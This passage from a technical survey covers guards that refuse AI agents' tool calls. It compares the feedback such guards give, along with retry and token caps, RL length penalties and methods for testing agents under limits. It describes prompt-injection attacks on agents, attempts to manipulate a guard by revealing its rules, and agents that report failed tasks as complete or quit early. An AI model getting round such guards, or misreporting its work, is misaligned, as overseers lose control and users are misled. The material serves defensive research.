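| Which rule it broke | "This breaks the budget rule." |
| What is missing | "The owner hasn't approved spending beyond the budget." |
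| How far over the limit it was | "70 is 30 more than the 40 you have left." |
| An action the guard would allow | "You can spend 40." |

An agent told only "not executed" can't tell a budget limit from a dropped connection, so it may reasonably send the same order again. If it also learns which rule blocked the order, it knows that resending won't help. If it learns that approval is missing too, it can ask for approval. It can work out from the amounts that 40 would go through, and the last reply gives that figure directly.

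The table lists replies by how much work they leave to the agent. This order doesn't match how much they reveal, because "you can spend 40" reveals the limit just as "30 more" does. An offer of 25 would reveal only that the limit is at least 25.

### Bare refusals and refusals with a reason

*LEANGUARD* measured how much it helps to tell an agent why its action was refused. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark that covers a shop, an airline and a phone company. They attempted every task three times: without a guard, with a guard that replied only that it had not executed the call, and with a guard that also returned the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

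| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 0 | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 0 | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later recovered | – | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and the guard then let the action through. Agents recovered 5.5% of refused actions after a bare refusal and 9.1% when they were given the reason, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). Giving the reason also reduced how often they sent the same call again and got the same answer, from 30% to 22%.

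The rise in completed tasks, 28 out of 1,390, could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Only 10 more completed tasks included a recovered action, so most of the rise must have another source. Compared with having no guard, refusing without a reason clearly lowered task success (p = 0.007), while the drop when a reason was given was small enough to be chance (p = 0.21). The guard did stop every call that its policy forbids. Without it, the agents made at least 33 such calls that changed data.

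Four of the five models completed more tasks when the refusal included a reason than when it didn't, by 2 to 6 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 75.9% with the bare refusal to 71.2% with reasons, even though its recovered actions rose from 3 to 10. The reasons probably didn't cause this drop. The model completed 43 tasks with the bare refusal but not with reasons, and in 35 of those, the guard refused no calls in the run with reasons, so the agent never saw one. The conversations differed anyway because both the model and the simulated customer vary from run to run. The same variation makes the other four models' gains uncertain.

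A smaller test agrees with the larger study. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 70 tasks that contained a planted malicious instruction and were likely to trigger a refusal. The agent completed 60% of the tasks when the guard explained which condition had failed, 53% when it replied only "Tool call denied", and 50% when it gave no notice. Among runs with a refusal, 56%, 70% and 77% respectively had at least one more refusal. The difference in completed tasks between an explanation and a bare denial is only five tasks.

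### What the agent needed to know

Even when they were told the reason for a refusal, agents recovered fewer than one in ten refused actions. *LEANGUARD* sorted 1,613 refusals from both kinds of guard by what would have fixed them. The last column adds what the agent would have needed to know.

| What would have fixed the call | Refusals | What the agent needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Different values, such as another payment method | 252 | The limit, or values the guard would allow |
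| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 | Which tools it may use |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | The missing step |
| The customer's approval | 185 | The missing approval |
| Nothing, because the agent had already done it | 191 | That the action is complete |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids it | 153 | That the refusal is final |

Telling the agent how far its action would exceed the budget would have helped with at most 16% of these refusals, though that is the natural feedback to give. In 21% of cases, the right response was to stop trying.

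### Computing a repair

For the 252 refusals caused by wrong values, *LEANGUARD* also searched for an allowed call automatically. The search goes through a short list of possible edits, in order of preference, and looks for new values x' that satisfy

EditOK(x, x') and policy(x') = allow

where x stands for the original values. EditOK is a condition that defines which edits preserve the user's intent. In the budget example, a purchase of 40 satisfies the policy, but it passes EditOK only if the task allows a smaller amount. A hotel deposit of 70 would not. The policy is a program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so each repair comes with a proof that the policy allows it.

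The search found a repair for 88 of the 252 refusals, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most were simple: 64 switched a refund to the original payment method, and 18 switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card.

The search ran on recordings, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This difference may overstate the benefit of suggesting a repair, because an agent that finds the right call is probably doing better on the rest of the task too.

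### When no message can help

*LEANGUARD* also tested its guard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In this test, the agents could read records but had no permission to change anything. With the guard, direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9% without it. But success on tasks without an attack also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

This happened even though the guard gave its full feedback. Of 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents completed only without the guard, 992 were medical tasks in which the guard had refused to register the patient, and another 810 required a change that nobody had authorised. In the phone-company tasks, which rarely require changes, success stayed at 75%. Explaining a refusal doesn't help an agent that has no way to get the permission it needs. Similarly, seeing exactly how their shell commands had changed didn't help agents that had no way to send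 another one intact.

Someone who sees such a fall in completed tasks should therefore look at the permissions before rewriting the messages.

### Why agents repeat blocked calls

A correct refusal can still leave the agent not knowing how to continue. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books business trips under a company manual. A user asks for business class on a short flight, which the manual allows only for an urgent reason. The user hasn't given one, so the agent should book economy. A guard called AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight.

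An explanation doesn't help if it is wrong. DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call and explains its verdict, blocked 50 calls in a row in one airline task, including harmless lookups. It required the agent to get the user's confirmation first, which the manual called for only when changing bookings. DynaGuard had no access to the calls it had already blocked, so it kept giving the same explanation, and the agent cycled through the same three lookups until it ran out of calls.

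Agents that stall this way also propose more calls. In one set of tasks, Llama 3.1 proposed about 5 calls per task without a guard and 18 with DynaGuard.

### How MENTOR finds a permitted next call

MENTOR is a guard that suggests what to do instead. A strong language model first translates the manual into formal rules, which then serve for every task. For example, "check the distance before any booking" becomes

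(no booking) W (distance check)

where W, or "weak until", means that the left side must hold until the right side happens, and forever if it never does. Other rules express duties, such as that a booking must eventually succeed, or restrict a call's inputs.

A program then works out every situation these rules distinguish. For each one, it marks the calls that would break a rule, either immediately or unavoidably later, and the calls that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. If the manual also forbids flights under 500 kilometres, the result for one trip is:

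| Situation | Blocked | Makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | Booking a train or flight, finishing | Checking the distance |
| Under 500 km | Booking a flight, finishing | Booking a train |
| 500 km or more | Finishing | Booking a train or flight |

Once a booking succeeds, the agent may finish.

The guard tracks the current situation as the agent works. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the guard blocks the call, quotes the rule, and supplies the exact call that checks the distance. If the problem is in the inputs, a constraint solver searches for values that satisfy the rules, and the guard suggests, for instance, the same flight in economy class. The guard lets through allowed calls that don't advance the task, but adds a reminder of what remains to be done.

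The suggestions are only as good as the translation of the manual, which is not guaranteed to be correct. The results were much worse when some other models did the translation. A second language model also has to interpret the user's request and any results in free text.

### Results against guards that only block

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks. One of them, MANTRA, has four sets of tasks, including safe software installation (Operations) and treating patients (Sneaky Sasquatch). The following table shows the share of successful runs, averaged over four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Of the guards compared, only MENTOR suggests a permitted next call.

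| Guard | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| Progent | 58% | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| MENTOR, text feedback | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |

The suggestions may not account for the whole gap. Progent's rules check each call without reference to earlier ones, and DynaGuard's judgments were often wrong. AgentSpec is the closest comparison because it can use the history and its rules came from the same translation procedure as MENTOR's. MENTOR's benefit over AgentSpec depended on the model. In Operations, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 34% of runs with AgentSpec and 61% with MENTOR. The largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 84% with AgentSpec and 79% with MENTOR. A capable model can sometimes work out the next step from a bare refusal.

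On AgentOrca, the second benchmark, Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR only with no guard. They used a stricter measure, counting only the tasks that an agent completed in all five runs. In banking, the four models completed 0% to 82% of tasks by this measure without a guard and 76% to 90% with MENTOR's text feedback. In healthcare, they completed 0% to 87% without a guard and 82% to 92% with the feedback.

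The main results exclude the third benchmark, SOP-Bench, because its scorer does not check the inputs of tool calls and so accepts some incorrect runs.

Commercial models improved less evenly. On MANTRA, by the same strict measure, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports an average gain of 20 percentage points on a similar measure, with four runs per task. Its method leads the agent through required steps as well as checking single actions.

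### Text feedback or masked tokens

MENTOR can also act before the agent has finished writing a call. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. MENTOR changes the probability p of each token as follows, and then scales the results so that they add up to 1:

```
0              if the token can lead only to blocked calls
p + 0.5 · b    if it leads towards a call that makes progress
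p              otherwise
```

The counter b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent does something else instead. Suppose the model would start a booking with probability 0.7, a distance check with 0.2, and some other allowed call with 0.1. Blocking the booking reduces its weight to 0, and boosting the check raises its weight to 0.7, while the other call stays at 0.1. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives the distance check a probability of about 88%.

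Masking helped Llama 3.1, the weakest model on MANTRA. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the model completed 21% of tasks in all five runs with text feedback and 42% with masking. In one task, it had to check the inventory before giving a patient food. When it got text feedback, it read the advice but repeated the blocked call and left the patient untreated. Masking prevented it from writing the forbidden call, so it checked the inventory and then treated the patient.

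The other three models averaged 59% with text and 49% with masking. On AgentOrca, all four models did better with text, including Llama 3.1 (76% against 43% in banking). Masking also led to many more calls, averaging 14 per airline task on MANTRA compared with 4 for text. One possible reason is that masking prevents an action without correcting the plan behind it. An agent that has written "next, book the train" in its context still has that plan and gets no message to change it.

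Masking has practical drawbacks too. It requires new code for each tool-call format and access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The guard must still check the finished call, because masking restricts each input separately and two permitted values can form a forbidden combination.

Text feedback is therefore the better default. Masking is worth trying when a small model keeps ignoring the text.

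### The case for hiding the reason

These results support telling the agent more, but they mostly concern ordinary business rules. When the limit is a safeguard, an agent that learns exactly what the limit blocks might find harmful actions that are still allowed.

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a system that doesn't tell the agent why an action failed. A language model writes a plan of tool calls, and a separate program executes it. Before each call, a gate checks whether the agent may use the tool, whether the call's possible impact is within the level set for the task, and whether an outside authority has cleared it. If the gate blocks a call, the model learns only that the step failed. It can't tell a blocked call from one that crashed, so it gets no information about the gate's limits.

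Guerin and Guerin cite a study in which attackers who adapted to a defence's visible behaviour broke all 12 defences tested. But those defences relied on a model's training, its prompts or filters, which an attacker can try to get past with persuasive or confusing input. KAIJU's gate is ordinary code, and showing its reasons doesn't make persuasive input any more effective against it. The argument for hiding reasons is stronger where the rule itself has gaps. KAIJU's experiments measured speed and completed queries, and didn't compare hidden reasons with visible ones.

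Deciding what to tell the agent is easier if you treat what happened, why it happened, and what the agent may do instead as separate pieces of information. A guard can disclose any of these without the others.

### What happened

The guard should always tell the agent that its action was refused and that nothing took effect. An agent that doesn't know this will record a payment that nobody made, or report an unfinished task as complete.

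KAIJU avoids this error because it reports the failed step to its model, but it hides that the failure was a refusal. The system may then retry with different inputs or use another tool. This makes sense if a server is down, but after a refusal it wastes effort at best.

An agent that mistakes a refusal for a technical fault will also mislead its user. For example, it will report that the payment service is broken when the user could have approved the payment.

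Telling an agent that its action was refused reveals that a guard exists, which is hardly a secret in most organisations. It reveals nothing about the criterion the guard applies.

### Why it happened

Whether to tell an agent why its action was refused depends on what the agent could do if it knew the rule exactly. If the rule is "get the customer's confirmation first", an agent that satisfies it has done what the designer wanted, so the designer has no reason to hide the rule. But some rules only approximate what the designer cares about. KAIJU, for instance, estimates the impact of some shell commands by looking for patterns in their text. A command can avoid these patterns and still be dangerous, so Guerin and Guerin have good reason to keep the patterns secret.

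Many rules require evidence, such as an approval or an urgent reason. Such rules are safe to disclose only if the agent can't supply the evidence itself. *LEANGUARD* requires a confirmation through a trusted channel, tied to the exact action and valid only once. MENTOR accepts an urgent reason only if it was in the user's request.

Ma and colleagues tested what happens when such a rule becomes known. In their guard, a language model describes each call with five fixed labels, such as whether its inputs match the user's request, and fixed rules then allow or deny the call. They gave this model 95 malicious calls, along with text that revealed the rule for allowing a call and told the model which labels to choose. The text lowered the risk label for 17% of the calls, but the guard permitted none of them, because the calls still didn't match the user's request. This is encouraging, but the test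 used only one model and one fixed text. An attacker who could revise the text after each failure might do better.

Whether to disclose exact numbers is a separate decision. Telling an agent its own remaining budget is harmless, and hiding it only leads to needless retries. But if a bank checks transfers above a certain amount for fraud, that threshold becomes much less useful once fraudsters know it. A number may also be someone else's secret, like the buyer's maximum price in the negotiation study by Shi and colleagues.

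Hiding a numerical limit from an agent does little without a cap on attempts, because each approval or refusal narrows the range of possible values. An agent still in training can also learn to avoid a limit from the reward it loses, as in the two-room example, even if no message mentions the limit.

### What the agent may do instead

Suggesting an alternative is often how the guard can help the agent most while revealing the least about its rules. If it refuses a business-class booking, it can reply, "Book this flight in economy." The agent can then finish the task without learning when the guard would accept business class. If the guard refuses an amount, it can suggest one that is safely within the limit.

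The alternative has to serve the user's request. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks the agent to refund Bob, but a planted note instructs it to send the money to an attacker. The guard blocks the transfer and replies that the recipient doesn't match the request. The agent can then pay Bob, and the attacker has learned nothing useful. If the user's own request is harmful, the guard shouldn't suggest a way to get closer to it. Any hint needs care, because recovery hints can lead agents to get around a denial, according to *From Denial to Detour* (2026).

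An allowed action may still not be what the user wants. Someone who asked for business class, for instance, might rather postpone the trip than fly economy. The agent should tell the user about any substitution that changes the outcome, and ask before making one that would be hard to undo.

### When there is no alternative

Sometimes the guard can't suggest an alternative action, and the agent should stop or involve a person. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that first names the problem, such as a missing user ID, and lets the agent try again. If the agent can't fix the call, the guard alerts a person and passes on the full history, including the guard's feedback.

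Advice to stop can also make an agent give up too early. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents create reports and issues in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while some of their tool calls failed. One common fault was a rate limit that blocked changes for one or five seconds. An agent that tried to finish with steps missing could get one more turn, with one of two messages. The neutral message only invited it to keep or revise its answer. The guided message listed the missing steps and explained when to retry, but ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

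GPT-4o mini completed 142 of 216 tasks with the neutral message and 124 with the guided one. In each of the 20 tasks that it completed only with the neutral message, the guided agent hit a rate limit, made no further calls, and reported that it couldn't finish, although the wait would have been five seconds at most. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the difference was too small to draw a conclusion.

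Gupta can't say which part of the message caused this, but the instruction to report incomplete work is a plausible cause. In a later experiment with a revised recovery policy, guided agents reached the correct result in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 for the neutral message. The agents faced faults rather than refusals, but a guard that replies only "blocked" leaves an agent with the same uncertainty. If the limit is temporary, the reply should include when to try again, and if the refusal is final, it should say so.

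## Capping retries, tokens and steps

Suppose a payment call fails one time in five because of a bad connection. An agent that tries up to three times fails only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if the call fails because it exceeds a fixed cap, every retry will fail too.

HTTP, the protocol that web services use, has signals for both cases. An overloaded service can return status 429 or 503 with a Retry-After field giving the number of seconds to wait. Status 403 means the service refuses the request, and the program shouldn't automatically send it again. An agent's harness can enforce both by holding a call until the retry time and answering an identical repeat of a refused call with the earlier refusal.

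If an agent gets no reply to a payment request, the payment may still have gone through, so a retry could pay the supplier twice. The usual remedy is to attach the same ID number to every attempt, so the bank can recognise a repeat and return the first result.

### Congestion on the early internet

The internet had a severe retry problem in the 1980s. A router that receives more packets than it can forward puts them in a queue, and when the queue is full, it drops the rest without notifying the sender. If a sender gets no acknowledgement in time, it sends the packet again. Resending is right if a faulty line lost the packet, but if the router is overloaded, every copy adds to the load. Senders that don't wait long enough also resend packets that are still in the queue, so the network carries the same data several times.

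In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes the collapse and several remedies. Senders estimated more accurately how long an acknowledgement should take, and they used *exponential backoff*, doubling their waiting time after each failed attempt. They also treated a lost packet as a sign of congestion, sharply reduced the amount of data in transit, and then increased it gradually.

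An agent that retries every second while a service is down sends 60 requests in the first minute. If it waits 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 seconds between attempts, it sends six. But if the service recovers after 32 seconds, the agent doesn't find out until its seventh attempt, at 63 seconds. Including a retry time in the error reply avoids most of this delay. When many agents fail together, each should also add a random amount to its wait, or they will all retry at the same moment.

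With backoff, the sender detects congestion only after a packet has been lost. *Explicit congestion notification*, an internet standard since 2001, gives an earlier signal. When a queue starts to grow, the router marks a packet instead of dropping it. The receiver reports the mark to the sender, which slows down as it would after a loss but has nothing to resend. Routers still drop packets when the queue overflows, so the hard limit remains. The equivalent for an agent is a notice such as "80 of 100 calls used", sent while the agent can still change its plan.

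### Loops that no cap covers

Most agent frameworks let developers cap the number of turns, but some developers leave the cap out or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for loops that could call a model or a tool indefinitely. Their program flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a cap (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14).

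In one project, the code prompts a model for a plan and, if it can't parse the answer, discards the error and prompts the model again. In another, an assistant published by NVIDIA, the code handles an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calling the model again. Each retry makes the conversation longer, so the next call uses more tokens.

A loop that ends only when the model returns something usable may never end. A cap has to work whatever the model returns, and it has to cover everything that repeats. If an agent may take at most 10 turns but an outer loop restarts it whenever a checker rejects its answer, the total number of turns is unlimited. Separate caps on nested loops also multiply, so three attempts at each of three levels allow 27 calls. A single cap on the total is easier to reason about.

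The study found code that could loop forever, but this doesn't show how often the code does so in use. It also left out agents that have a valid cap but make no progress, such as those that repeat a blocked call until their turns run out.

### When the attempts run out

Anyone who caps the number of attempts must also decide what happens after the last one. Two recent designs handle this in opposite ways, and one of them is *Think Before You Act*.

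*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that checks calls that change data, and messages in which the agent gives up, before they take effect. If the gate flags a call, the harness discards it and the agent revises it, at most twice. An agent that tries to give up gets one revision. The feedback accompanies only the next attempt and doesn't stay in the history, so it can't fill up the context, but the agent may repeat the mistake later in the run.

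The last permitted revision executes without a check, so the gate can't block the agent forever. This also means the gate, like the checker in *The Verifier Tax*, is not a hard limit and is a poor choice for actions that are difficult to undo.

In a test with GPT-4.1 on 50 airline tasks, the agent completed 50% of tasks without the gate, 68% with one revision and 72% with two. The second revision added only two tasks, which could easily be chance. Flagging every data-changing call once, whether or not it was wrong, left the result at 50%, so GPT-4.1 seems to have benefited from the gate's judgement. For gpt-oss-120b, flagging every such call helped as much as the full gate, which suggests that the gain came mainly from having a second try.

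*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also allows two retries, but its guard then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guard turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. Across the six models tested, 20% to 32% of failures consisted of repeated calls to the same unsuitable tool, so a cap could prevent wasted retries in many runs.

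This design keeps the limit intact, but the task has to wait until someone responds. The plan-checking guard of Sun and colleagues instead ends the run after three checks, which doesn't require anyone on call but leaves the task unfinished.

### What a token cap costs

A token cap can stop a model in the middle of a tool call, so the harness may receive half a script. Services that run language models usually report why the text ended, and the harness should use this to reject an incomplete call rather than try to repair it. When the cap ends a whole run, the harness must also decide what to do with the unfinished work. SWE-agent, a program for coding agents, submits whatever edits exist at that point.

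Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured how a token cap affects an agent that repairs short Python functions. They ran an open model, qwen3-coder-30B, 544 times per condition. A cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, lowered the share of tasks solved from 73.5% to 53.5% and the number of tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179.

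Most of the saving came from stopping failing runs early. Without the cap, 136 runs continued to a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and they accounted for most of the tokens spent. The cap also stopped some runs that would have succeeded on a later attempt. On a smaller set of tasks, the success rate was 63% with a cap of one attempt, 71% with two and 82% with four.

### Cut-off answers in training

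Developers also cap the length of answers during reinforcement learning, and must decide how to score answers that hit the cap. The simplest method is to count them as wrong, but this penalises sound reasoning for being long.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method for reasoning models, leaves cut-off answers out of the training update, which is called *overlong filtering*. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. DAPO also penalizes long answers before they reach the cap. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer earns 1 before the penalty, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

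DAPO's ablation added one technique at a time:

| Technique added | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO alone) | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | 36% |
| More room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| Penalty that starts before the cap | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Dropping questions that the model always or never solves | 50% |

The two length techniques gained 6 and 3 points, but a different order might have given different gains.

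Filtering and the gradual penalty don't always help. *VL Norm* (2025) found neither effective in experiments on arithmetic puzzles. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because filtered answers aren't penalized, however long they are. This resembles the windup of a clipped policy's mean. The gradual penalty produced the shortest answers, which limited exploration.

Filtering can also remove too much data. If six of eight answers to a question hit the cap and are filtered out, and the other two are both correct, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers were long, so the filter discarded most of each batch and the reward stopped improving until the cap was raised.

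The evidence for agents is also mixed. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that filtering out cut-off runs made a coding agent's reward fall until training collapsed, although an earlier project, DeepSWE, had found that it made training more stable. SWE-Master attributes the difference to its starting model and harder training data. As a compromise, *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) still counts cut-off runs in the average that other runs are compared with, but doesn't train the model on their text. *FrogNano* (2026) gives half credit to a run that solved the task but hit a limit.

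A length penalty creates a different problem in long tasks, because it can teach the agent to quit the difficult ones. Suppose success earns 1 point, and every run loses 0.5 points multiplied by the share of its allowed turns that it uses. Giving up after 2 of 100 turns loses 0.01 points, while using all 100 loses 0.5, so a full attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than 49% of the time. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) leaves out the length penalty for this reason, and gives a reward of 0 to a run that reaches the cap without a solution. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps a penalty but also applies it to wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

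Another option is to let training runs continue past the budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of teaching agents to stay within a budget. Cutting runs off at the budget gave a within-budget success rate that was, on average, 7.6 percentage points below the best method's. Letting over-budget runs finish but giving them no reward reduced the gap to 3.3 points. A run that finishes late gives the agent more to learn from but takes more computing time.

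### Showing the agent what is left

A budget display is easy to add, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Nabi and colleagues told some agents about the 1,532-token cap and gave others an irrelevant sentence of similar length, saying the task was part of a batch of evaluations.

| Text added under the same cap | Solved tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 60.7% |
| Statement of the budget | 57.9% |

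Agents given an irrelevant sentence did at least as well as agents told their budget, so the difference between the first and last rows doesn't show that stating the budget helps. The experiment can't explain why the irrelevant sentence did so well. A countdown after every turn made no difference either. Agents solved 58.0% of tasks with it and 58.7% with an irrelevant line in its place. An agent with enough tokens for only about two attempts has few ways to use budget information.

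Search agents have more choice about how to use a budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let such agents call a search tool and a page-opening tool up to 100 times each. Showing the agents how many calls they had left raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three benchmarks. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% with 10 calls per tool and the count shown, about the same as the 12.6% it scored with 100 calls per tool and no count.

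The display also came with advice on using tools at different budget levels and a reminder to make the best use of what was left. There was no comparison with irrelevant text, so some of the gain may come from the additional words. Tool calls are easier for an agent to count than tokens, so a display of calls may be more useful than a display of tokens.

Knowing the remaining budget helps an agent only if it can also judge how much the task still needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording runs by five models in four environments, then replaying each run turn by turn and asking the same model how much more it would need, or whether success had become impossible. In all four environments, every model underestimated how much more it would need more often than it overestimated it. In runs that later failed, the models usually still predicted success after using 60%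 of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last 20%.

Even these late warnings are useful. Stopping a run when the model output a warning that success was impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training can teach agents to use a display of their remaining budget. Lamb and colleagues showed their agents the total and remaining budget at every turn. Before additional training, a 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37% of tasks within 36 steps. Training that rewarded success only within the budget raised this share and taught the agent to combine calls when steps were scarce. With 10 steps, it made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about one for an agent trained without regard to the budget. The improvement carried over to budgets not used in training.

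### Stopping too early

An agent that pays attention to a limit may also stop too soon. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Cognition (2025), which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it judged its context to be nearly full, even though it had plenty of room. Cognition's remedy was to enable a context of 1 million tokens but use only 200,000. This works only if the harness manages the 200,000-token limit, because the agent now plans as if it had 1 million.

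Harsh penalties in training may have a similar effect. When Lamb and colleagues gave every run that went over budget a reward of −1, whether or not it solved the task, agents generally kept to the budget best. But their success within the budget averaged 6.0 points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 points below when over-budget runs earned 0. Lamb and colleagues suggest the penalty made agents hesitant near the limit.

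Agents also stop early for reasons unrelated to a limit. Without a display, the search agents of Liu and colleagues often stopped because they judged an answer sufficient or were stuck, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 of its 100 searches. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent marked its task complete. One of these agents had delivered a partial file with 49 answers and had nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A harness that checked the file for missing answers could have sent that agent back to work, but a larger budget wouldn't have helped.

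## Testing how an agent behaves under a limit

Suppose a paying agent has 6,000 dollars and ten invoices of 500 dollars each. A tester switches on the bank's silent cap of 200 dollars at the third invoice and switches it off again after the fifth. If the agent doesn't notice, the log looks like this:

| Invoice | Cap | Chosen | Executed | Agent's ledger | True balance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
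| 2 | Off | 500 | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 3 | On | 500 | 200 | 4,500 | 4,800 | 300 |
| 4 | On | 500 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 600 |
| 5 | On | 500 | 200 | 3,500 | 4,400 | 900 |
| 6 | Off | 500 | 500 | 3,000 | 3,900 | 900 |
| 7 | Off | 500 | 500 | 2,500 | 3,400 | 900 |

The gap stays at 900 dollars after the tester removes the cap. If the tester had left the cap on until the end, the log couldn't have shown whether the agent ever corrects its ledger. The heated chamber also showed no problem until its target changed.

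### Setting up the runs

A test should log the chosen action where it leaves the agent, and the executed action as close as possible to where it takes effect. For a payment, the log of the executed action should come from the bank's record rather than the reply the agent receives.

It is worth comparing what the two actions do, not just their text. When Yang and colleagues compared shell commands as plain text, they counted 15 of 35 harmless differences as changes. They also found that one fault can hide another. On a path with two damaging steps, 38 of 69 failures appeared only after the first step was repaired, so it helps to repeat the test after each repair.

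Next, run the same tasks under several versions of the limit. For an order of 500 dollars, these could be:

| Version | Amount sent | Reply to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 | "Success" |
| Silent cap | 200 | "Success" |
| Announced cap | 200 | "200 of 500 sent" |
| Bare refusal | 0 | "Not executed" |
| Refusal with feedback | 0 | "Not executed. Single transfers are capped at 200, but you may send several." |

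The announced cap matters because a silent cap and a refusal differ in both the amount sent and what the agent is told. If you tested only those two, you couldn't tell which difference caused a change in the agent's behaviour.

The runs without a limit show how often the agent fails anyway. Tasks that stay below the limit, such as paying a 150-dollar invoice, are also useful. If the agent starts refusing small payments or checking every one, the limit or its description is causing harm where it should have no effect.

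*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test whether agents know when not to act. Each of its 263 pairs has one task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should decline or ask about. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59% of those they should decline or ask about, so testing only one kind of task would have been misleading.

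*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) found an even larger contrast on questions that needed no tool. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool for 78% of them and Qwen2.5-72B for none, although the two models are about the same size.

Some runs will never reach the limit, for instance because the agent splits its payments from the start. Leaving these runs out would hide the benefit of telling the agent about the limit in advance. Evaluators should report the results for all runs first, and then separately for those in which the limit changed or blocked an action.

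### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Record gap | The difference between the agent's record and the true state, at fixed points in the run |
| Attempts per refused action | Further calls with the same purpose after a refusal, counting identical and altered calls separately |
| False completion rate | Failed runs that the agent reports as complete, divided by all failed runs |
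| Success and violations | The share of runs that succeed or fail, with and without a violation |
| Recovery time | Steps from the end of the limit until the agent's record and behaviour are back to normal |

A language model may not keep an explicit ledger, so the tester has to ask it for the balance. The question could prompt the agent to check the balance, which would change the rest of the run. The tester can avoid this by copying the conversation, asking the question in the copy without giving the agent any tools, and discarding the copy.

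The amounts in a test question should reveal which record the agent used. If the bank holds 1,400 dollars but the ledger shows 500, a question about an 800-dollar purchase works because only the bank balance covers it, whereas both balances cover a 300-dollar purchase. Similarly, the tools in Soni's benchmark return values that differ from what a model probably remembers, so the answer reveals whether the model used the result. In 30% of the tasks that needed a tool, Llama-3.1-8B called the tool and then ignored what it returned.

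The false completion rate should be a share of failed runs, because a limit that causes more failures also gives the agent more chances to report a failed run as complete. If 20 of 100 runs fail and the agent reports 10 of those as complete, the rate is 50%. If a stricter limit makes 60 runs fail and the agent reports 30 of those as complete, the rate is still 50%, although three times as many users are misled. The number of false completions is therefore worth reporting too.

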